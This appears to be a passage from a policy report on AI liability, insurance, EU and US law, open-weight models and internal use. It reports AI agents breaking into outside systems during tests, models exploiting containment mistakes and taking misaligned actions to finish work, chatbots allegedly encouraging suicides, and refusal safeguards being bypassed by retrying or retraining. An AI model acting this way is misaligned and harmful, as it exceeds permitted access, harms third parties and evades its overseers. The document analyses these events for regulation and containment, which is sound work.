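Weil disagrees, arguing that the public can reasonably bear the small risk of a larger nuclear accident because regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of increasingly capable AI, so Weil wants its developers and their insurers to bear the whole risk.

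The $2 billion example partly supports each of them. If insurance covered the first $16 billion of harm, the precaution would lower the fair premium by $128 million. That is more than the $80 million it saves a developer that can pay only $10 billion, so the cap gives such a developer a stronger incentive to take the precaution. But the precaution costs more than $128 million, so the developer would still skip it. Nuclear operators' precautions don't depend on insurance alone, because operators also need a licence.

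### What insurers cover now

Insurers have been excluding AI risk from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. No admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered replacement cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through both general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes.

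Most insurance policies still didn't mention AI in September, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Such a policy may cover a loss involving AI, but the customer could have to go to court to find out. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects AI exclusions to cause disputes too. For example, if an accountant checks a tax return that an AI model drafted and misses an error, lawyers could argue about whether the model or the accountant caused the loss.

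These clauses mainly affect businesses that use AI, so they pressure developers only indirectly. A hospital without cover may refuse to buy a model unless the developer promises to pay for the model's mistakes. If the developer refuses, the hospital may use the model more cautiously or not at all. People the hospital harms are in a weaker position, because they may find that neither the hospital's insurer nor the developer will pay.

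A few companies see an opportunity. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor all of a customer's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. This is close to what supporters of regulation by insurance want, since the insurer could see what the agents do. But the $10 million Harbor had just raised is far too little to back insurance against a catastrophe. Trout doubts that a suitable insurer for catastrophic AI risk will appear unless the government requires the cover.

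### Harms that leave nobody to sue

A payment that falls due after a disaster can't deter a developer if the disaster destroys the courts or kills everyone who could sue. The multiplier needed to keep the expected payment equal to the harm grows without limit as the chance of having to pay approaches zero, and at zero no multiplier is large enough. The developer's staff would presumably die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but only for the sake of their own lives. Trout also thinks overconfidence is common in young industries like AI.

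The government could instead collect the money in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on the risk. A company that can't pay for a disaster may still be able to pay a charge based on the risk. Shavell gives the example of a firm that has $100,000 and creates a 1% chance of $1 million in harm. The firm couldn't pay the $1 million, but it could pay a $10,000 tax, which equals the expected harm.

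For human extinction, though, the insurance premium would depend almost entirely on guesswork, and respected experts could arrive at very different figures. Putting a price on the risk also lets a rich enough developer pay and go ahead, which is acceptable for pollution but not for a substantial chance of killing everyone.

A rule against creating the risk, like the ban on unsafe releases that New York dropped, avoids this problem because the state can enforce it before any disaster that would shut down the courts.

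## Liability for AI harm in courts and statutes

Liability can deter a developer only if the people its model harms have a realistic chance of winning in court. Americans who sue mostly rely on negligence and product liability, which judges developed for careless people and faulty goods. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

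### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In a strict product liability case, the claimant must prove a defect in the product instead of carelessness.

Courts expect companies to avoid physically injuring strangers, but they rarely make companies pay for a stranger's purely financial loss. Suppose a bank builds a customer service tool on a general-purpose model, and a criminal persuades the tool to empty a pensioner's account. The pensioner has never dealt with the model's developer, so a court would be unlikely to make the developer pay. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves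 much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

The pensioner also has to show what was wrong with the model. Nobody can point to a failed part in a model, as an engineer might point to a split brake hose after a car crash, so the pensioner's expert would probably have to describe a safer design, such as one with an extra filter, and show that it would have stopped the criminal without making the tool useless. Ramakrishnan would let a case reach the jury without such evidence if the model did something like a crime or clearly fell short of the safety people could expect. Product liability law already has a similar rule, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed.

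Causation may be the hardest step. The bank wrote the tool's instructions and connected it to the accounts, and a criminal committed the theft. Arnold warned in a written statement to the US Senate that courts may treat deliberate misuse or alteration of a model as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm. The developer could then escape liability even if it was best placed to prevent the misuse.

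If the bank refunds the pensioner, the loss becomes the bank's, and its contract with the developer probably limits what it can recover.

Several of these problems do not arise in the best-known American lawsuits. Most of these cases involve deaths rather than financial losses, the user was talking directly to the company's own chatbot, and a transcript often survives.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

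Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let all the others proceed.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a critic of the ruling, answers that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the harder question is who the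 speaker is. He also notes that she declined to call the output speech only "at this stage", so she could have changed her mind later.

Her ruling on product liability may matter more. She held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages. Goldman considers the distinction between defects and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's design flaws without discussing what the app tells people.

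The distinction between ideas and design would be hard to apply in a case about catastrophic misuse. If a model gave someone correct instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer would argue that the harm came from ideas, and the victims' lawyers would argue that it came from a missing filter, which is part of the design. The lawyers' description seems better, since a company can add a filter without changing what the model has learned, but no appeals court has had to choose between the two.

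Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google had helped integrate its models into the app and supplied computing services. Goldman worries that, under this reasoning, any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for what they build. He expects this would push developers to stop licensing their models and offer only their own products. But Conway relied on Google's unusually close involvement, so a developer that only sells access to its model could argue that its case is different.

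JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. No higher court will therefore review Conway's order in the case, which remains a preliminary decision that other judges may follow or ignore.

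### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces a much larger group of suits. The first to become well known was *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods.

| Case | What the claimants allege | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A chatbot formed an intense relationship with a 14-year-old and encouraged his suicide | Settled in January 2026 after most claims survived |
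| *Raine* and the cases joined with it | GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, encouraged suicides and delusions | Coordinated before one San Francisco court since early 2026, with more suits filed in October |
| Adams and Soelberg | ChatGPT confirmed a man's belief that his mother was spying on him, before he killed her and himself | One suit in the San Francisco group, and another that a federal judge let proceed in April 2026 |
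| Florida State University | ChatGPT encouraged and informed the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting | OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suits in autumn 2026 |

The San Francisco plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal ideas, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o sooner. No American regulator could have made OpenAI wait, but if a jury accepts the allegation, the early launch will be evidence of carelessness.

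OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it wrote that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards and violated its terms of use. The first point is relevant to causation and may persuade a jury. The second is weaker, because a company that knows teenagers ignore terms of use can foresee such violations.

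The Florida State cases come closest to the disasters that safety laws address, because a user is accused of getting help from a chatbot to attack other people. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

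The argument about facts has some merit. A library isn't liable because a murderer consulted its chemistry books, and making developers pay whenever a criminal learned something useful would make chatbots much worse for everybody else. But a chatbot, unlike a library, can exchange messages with the murderer for weeks and can detect that his questions have turned to crowds and ammunition. If the judge dismisses the suits because the information was true, the ruling could also protect a developer whose model gives true information about pathogens.

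### What companies changed after people sued

Character.AI announced suicide prevention resources on the day Garcia filed her suit, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although it cited low use rather than the litigation.

The timing suggests that the suits had some effect before any jury had awarded damages. They weren't the only cause, since regulators and legislators were pressing the same companies about children at the same time. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue. The companies made all these changes after the products were released and the deaths had occurred. The changes show that liability can make companies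 fix a product, but they are weaker evidence that it makes companies delay releasing one.

### The new European rules

Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 product liability directive covered software. The revised directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Liability is strict, and a manufacturer can't contract out of it.

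A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose what the court ordered;
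- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctions in normal use.

If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. An American plaintiff can also get documents through discovery, but usually has no such presumption and may have to pay experts to explain the documents.

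The directive also differs in that a company's liability doesn't shrink when a third party contributes to the damage, so a maker remains liable if a hacker exploits a weakness in its product. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control becomes a manufacturer itself. In the bank example, an injured customer might be able to sue both the bank and the developer.

But the pensioner couldn't use the directive to recover the money, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for business, and the loss of data not used for work. Companies can't claim under it, so Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026, would have had to rely on some other law.

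EU product liability law may also not cover harmful advice from chatbots. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble similarly excludes information. European judges will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives the same advice is more like the newspaper or like software that miscalculates a dose. Conway drew a similar distinction when she separated the app from the ideas in it.

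Developers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A developer might use this defence after a new kind of attack. The claimant could answer that everyone knew attackers would find some way past the safeguards, even if nobody knew how.

Until the AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, products will have fewer safety rules to break, so the presumption based on breaking them will arise in fewer cases.

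The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to sue a company for fault, including over losses that product liability doesn't cover. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence and presumed that the company's fault caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Fault claims therefore remain subject to 27 national legal systems, some much more favorable to claimants than others.

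### American bills and state laws

The AI LEAD Act would do in the United States part of what the directive does in Europe. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

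Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under the bill, the business that deployed an AI system could have to pay if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Making the deployer pay would help victims and give deployers such as hospitals and banks a reason to ask whether their supplier is solvent.

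A federal bill to set product liability standards for AI systems defines those systems too broadly. Its definition, as given in Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, includes any software that facilitates predictions or decisions using "algorithmic or computational methods", which would cover a spreadsheet. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

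In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents and make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Existing law is unclear about this liability. For example, an agent asked to tidy a database might break into another company's server to find a missing file. The user did not intend the break-in and may have been unable to prevent it, while the developer can say that it never gave the instruction. The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties on developers for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, but a penalty paid to the government doesn't compensate the company whose server was breached.

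States have begun to bar some defences. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or blame somebody else, such as a human attacker. The law therefore helps a company whose server an AI agent broke into more than it helps victims of a human attacker. Utah similarly bars companies from excusing a violation of certain consumer laws by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

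The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce extreme risks, offers states two stricter model bills. One would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" altered it. Customers' retraining is foreseeable, so the developer would stay liable for the usual results. Courts would judge whether a model was defective partly by how rigorously the developer had tested it before release.

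The institute's other bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. A victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an "absence of human control". The campaigners expect this to make developers fix their models before release. Courts would no longer have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, but a developer could still be unable to pay the damages.

### Whether good conduct should bring protection from suits

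Other proposals would limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published details of how they trained and specified a model, as VentureBeat reported in *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The protection would have covered mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used AI for clients, but not reckless conduct. Developers only had to disclose their methods, so a company with mediocre methods would have qualified if it disclosed them.

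Texas's 2025 AI law instead rewards compliance by giving a company a defence if it substantially follows a federal guide to managing AI risk. The defence applies only to suits the state brings under that law. Early drafts of California's SB 813 went further by offering developers certified by an outside body a defence against injury claims, rather than just letting them cite the audit.

Supporters of shields first argue that American liability is unpredictable. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes it as the most expansive system in the world, built by judges mostly without a vote by any legislature. A developer can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. With a shield, the developer knows what to do and has a reason to invite auditors in. Without one, a company takes a risk by looking for problems, because a plaintiff's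 lawyer can later show the jury every internal report of a danger it didn't fully fix, while a company that never looked has no such reports.

Opponents reply that a shield removes the incentive to do anything the auditor doesn't ask for. If a $20 million certificate eliminated $1 billion in expected damages, a developer would buy the certificate and save the $200 million it might otherwise have spent on better safeguards. Where a state has no safety standard of its own, the threat of a lawsuit may be the developer's only reason to consider those safeguards. A shield also leaves the victims to bear their own losses.

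In American medicine, regulatory approval blocks some lawsuits but not others. Since a 2008 Supreme Court decision, patients generally can't sue over the design of a medical device that went through the FDA's full premarket review. In 2009, the Court let patients sue drug makers over inadequate warnings even though the FDA had approved the labels. In both cases, the FDA had examined the product in detail. A certificate based on today's AI tests would be a much weaker reason to take away someone's right to sue.

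The current California approach seems better than immunity. A good audit is evidence of care, so it should count in a developer's favour, but only for the risks the auditor examined, and only until the developer learns of a new one. Legislators could separately address developers' fear of creating damaging records, for example by barring plaintiffs from using a safety report as proof of carelessness if the developer promptly acted on it. LawAI has urged Congress to keep state liability law in force and make clear that AI systems are products. It also wants Congress to say that generative AI falls outside Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post.

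### Suing before the harm

Courts can also order a company to stop providing a service. In April 2026, a woman who had sued the week before told a San Francisco judge that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the ex-boyfriend's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order came quickly because the danger was specific and locking one account put almost no burden on OpenAI.

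State attorneys general can act for a whole population. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The complaints also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing, and Iowa added a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents. A state that alleges deception generally doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest step for private claimants.

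The Federal Trade Commission has similar powers nationally. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents". Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

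The Federal Trade Commission can act before anyone is injured if a practice is "likely to cause" substantial injury, but it must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm and that the benefits don't outweigh it. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain a 20-year order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. It can also challenge deceptive statements, which could include a published safety framework that a developer didn't follow. The commission might therefore enforce promises that states required developers to publish.

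On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed the most ambitious suit, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026). They also claim that building self-improving AI or pursuing superintelligence is unlawful (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

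The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs win an injunction but not damages. They have to show that they lost money or property, and they say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023 in a doctors' association's case against an insurer.

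Winning the injunction will be much harder. California judges can decline to use this law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and halting five companies' research would. The defendants can also argue that the legislature considered the danger when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. Much of the groups' evidence is warnings from the companies' executives, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". An estimate about AI in general doesn't show that a particular model is dangerous. And if courts treat such warnings as admissions, executives will stop giving them.

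The groups have better evidence from 2026, when agents attacked real organizations during tests. A judge who refused to freeze the industry could still order one company not to run such tests until it showed that its agents could not reach outside systems.

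## Open weights, foreign models and internal use

A rule attached to release works best when a developer in the country that sets the rule hosts its own model and keeps it contained until launch. Many models don't meet these conditions. Amazon, the French company Mistral and China's Moonshot AI all published the weights of large models in the last three months of 2026. The AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during their developers' own tests.

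### Why nobody can take weights back

A developer can monitor or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can do neither to a copy that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machine. That copy keeps working even if the developer later publishes a safer version. A licence can forbid criminal use, but criminals will ignore it. A government could order Hugging Face to delete a model's page, but this would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

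Further training can also remove the safeguards built into the weights. A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on examples of refusals, which changes its responses but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can then train it to comply, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse this way. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without needing to retrain it.

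Mistral reports that its Large 4 model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 refuses 94%. But when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, it helped them develop attacks without resisting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mistral's figures come from standard sets of prompts, which may be a poor guide to how a model responds to skilled testers.

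A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that later training has less to unlock. This is more promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialized, than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

Mistral opened a hosted preview of Large 4 on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

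But Mistral kept training the model in the meantime. Its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers also received later versions, they examined a weaker model than the one anyone can now download. A law requiring a preview should make the developer either publish the version that people tested or restart the preview.

### The case for publishing anyway

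The June order against Anthropic is a good argument for open weights. One letter from Washington cut off Fable's customers around the world for 18 days, but a hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected. Amazon (2026) gives a similar reason for publishing the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, saying that customers want to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data.

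AISI adds that people can use open-weight models without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw a model they rely on. Researchers also need weights for some safety research, including some of AISI's own.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a tool that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. A large AI company would have little reason to build either. A sensible rule would exempt small models like these, but they don't show that it is safe to publish a trillion-parameter model.

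Open weights also push prices down. In AISI's tests, hacking tasks cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 each with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attackers benefit from low prices too. A long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models. Nvidia organized an open letter against this, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, according to Masnick (2026). Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign but said it also opposed a ban. Masnick objected that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. All these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic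 competes with those models. According to Mozilla, Washington had decided against a ban by September.

### What a new model adds

A fair test of an open release is its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. A model that repeats what a search engine would find adds very little risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a version of this test in 2024. They start with a specific threat, such as phishing, and ask how easily people can already carry it out and how well existing defences work. They then look for evidence of what the model adds and ask how hard it would be to defend against that.

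The answer depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index of general ability and counted the days since a closed model had first reached it. AISI and the research group Epoch AI made similar comparisons for hacking, AISI most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

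| What was compared | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model, 3 December (Raschka) | Ergo | 177 days |
| Hacking, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, December (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months when its weights came out |

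AISI found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, one of the two models covered by the June order. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than five months after the order. Even a permanent ban on Mythos 5 would therefore have kept that level of hacking ability from the public for only about five months. Defenders could patch a lot of software in that time, but a ban would achieve little after that.

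The gap also varies by task. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on one coding benchmark, 77.9 to 75.2, but scored only 35.7 to Fable's 70.2 on a benchmark of scientific work. Ergo trails Kimi in general ability, so publishing it probably gave attackers little new. But Ergo did better on Amazon's private software tasks, so a regulator would still need to test the specific ability it worried about.

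The marginal-risk test can also let danger build up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule allows any release that raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack by no more than two percentage points over the best model already available. Ten successive releases could each pass and together raise the chance by 20 points. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting the total increase over what was available on a fixed date, and raising that limit only if defences had improved since then.

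The comparison should also be with what attackers can already get. If a closed model has the same ability but its filters block nearly every attempt to misuse it, an open version gives attackers much more than they already had.

### How the EU treats open-source models

The EU's AI Act gives developers of open-source models a limited exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anybody use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or restrict products with many users.

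A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, and the Act presumes that risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Franzen reported that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be about 2 × 10^25. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but Mistral may well have the full safety duties for the model in the EU and none under California's SB 53, whose threshold is 10^26.

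The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing a systemic risk. This is useful because developers can train small models on the answers of larger ones.

Altered copies are harder to regulate. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less, so generally no one has to assess the altered copy. The original developer's risk assessment before release should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

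### What a government can do about foreign models

A government has power over a foreign developer's business in its own country. It can block a hosted service, forbid local cloud companies to offer the model, and tell banks and hospitals not to use it. It can also fine the developer, though the fine may be difficult to collect if the developer has no local assets.

A government can do very little about downloads of open-weight models. A US ban on using Kimi K3.1 Pro would deprive American security teams of a cheap tool, while a gang abroad could keep using it to attack American hospitals. A ban makes more sense if the government is worried about a hidden flaw in the model or the transfer of customers' data to China, though a company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send data to anyone.

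Governments can more easily restrict misuse of the largest models because they can regulate the cloud companies that rent out the hardware. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it. Governments could make cloud companies verify large customers' identities and cut off those who attack people. Attackers could still rent machines abroad, steal access to someone else's or use a smaller model.

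Governments can also test foreign models. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Such results give defenders some idea of how long they have to prepare, although they don't restrain Moonshot.

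### Whether strict rules drive developers abroad

Opponents of strict rules warn that developers will move elsewhere, and the encryption controls of the 1990s offer some support. The controls restricted software written in the United States, so in 1999 the American company RSA Data Security began selling strong encryption through an Australian subsidiary that employed local programmers.

That rule depended on where people wrote the software, so companies could avoid it by moving the work. A rule that depends on where a company sells its model gives it much less reason to move. A developer in Singapore that wants European customers has the same duties as one in Paris. A developer might still launch late or skip the market, which is a bigger worry for a small market such as Britain than for the EU.

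There is little sign so far that AI safety rules have made developers relocate. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres and published the weights almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. But Mistral appeals to customers partly because it is European, so other companies might choose differently. SB 53 is also a weak test, because moving a company would cost far more than publishing a safety plan.

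China reviews chatbots before their public launch, yet Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. They can publish weights or serve customers abroad without going through that review, so it gives them little reason to leave China, though it does encourage them to release models in ways it doesn't cover. Other countries can expect the same if they regulate hosted services more strictly than downloads.

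### Models that only their developer can use

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026, when only certain customers could get Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily for coding, generating data and other work. The company did not think the model had dangerous goals of its own, but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to complete its work.

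In July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that summer.

Rules about release would have done little to prevent the break-ins at Anthropic. They happened during tests before deployment, and the research model was internal, so there was no release of it for officials to review. A duty to test could even make such accidents more common, because new laws might require this kind of test.

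A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore also require developers to contain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The filter blocks these actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched records of its recent internal tests and found containment mistakes that models had made use of, although none had let them break into outside systems. Lawmakers could require filters and searches like these without affecting release dates.

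Internal models can also speed up AI research. A company whose staff use a model heavily for coding, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, may build its next model sooner.

A long review before release could increase the developer's lead over everyone else. If officials held back a model for six months, the developer could use it in the meantime to build the next one, unless the rule also covered internal use. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how large the lead was. Raschka's comparison, for example, covers only publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

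### Internal use under SB 53 and the SAFE AI Act

In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". California's SB 53 already partly covers internal use, and the SAFE AI Act would go much further.

| | SB 53 | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | The developer reviews its own risk assessments before extensive use | Government evaluators test the model |
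| During internal use | The developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months | Evaluators work inside the company, and officials can limit how fast its models gain abilities |
| Power to stop it | None | The Secretary of Commerce can block a dangerous model |
| Timing | In force | Mostly 18 months after it becomes law |

SB 53's summaries are confidential, and developers can choose a different reasonable schedule for submitting them. By the time the state reads one, the company may have moved on to its next model. Each summary also gives the developer's own assessment of the risk, so it may omit dangers the developer missed.

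In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. Resident evaluators would be well placed to catch such incidents. But companies run models internally all day and often change them, so testing every version before anyone used it would nearly halt research. The government would do better to set thresholds, such as a large jump in hacking ability or permission to act on the internet without supervision, and require a test only when a model crosses one.

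### Which mechanisms still work

| Mechanism | Downloadable weights | Foreign developer | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Useful mainly before publication | Enforceable if the developer does business locally | Works if the law covers unreleased models |
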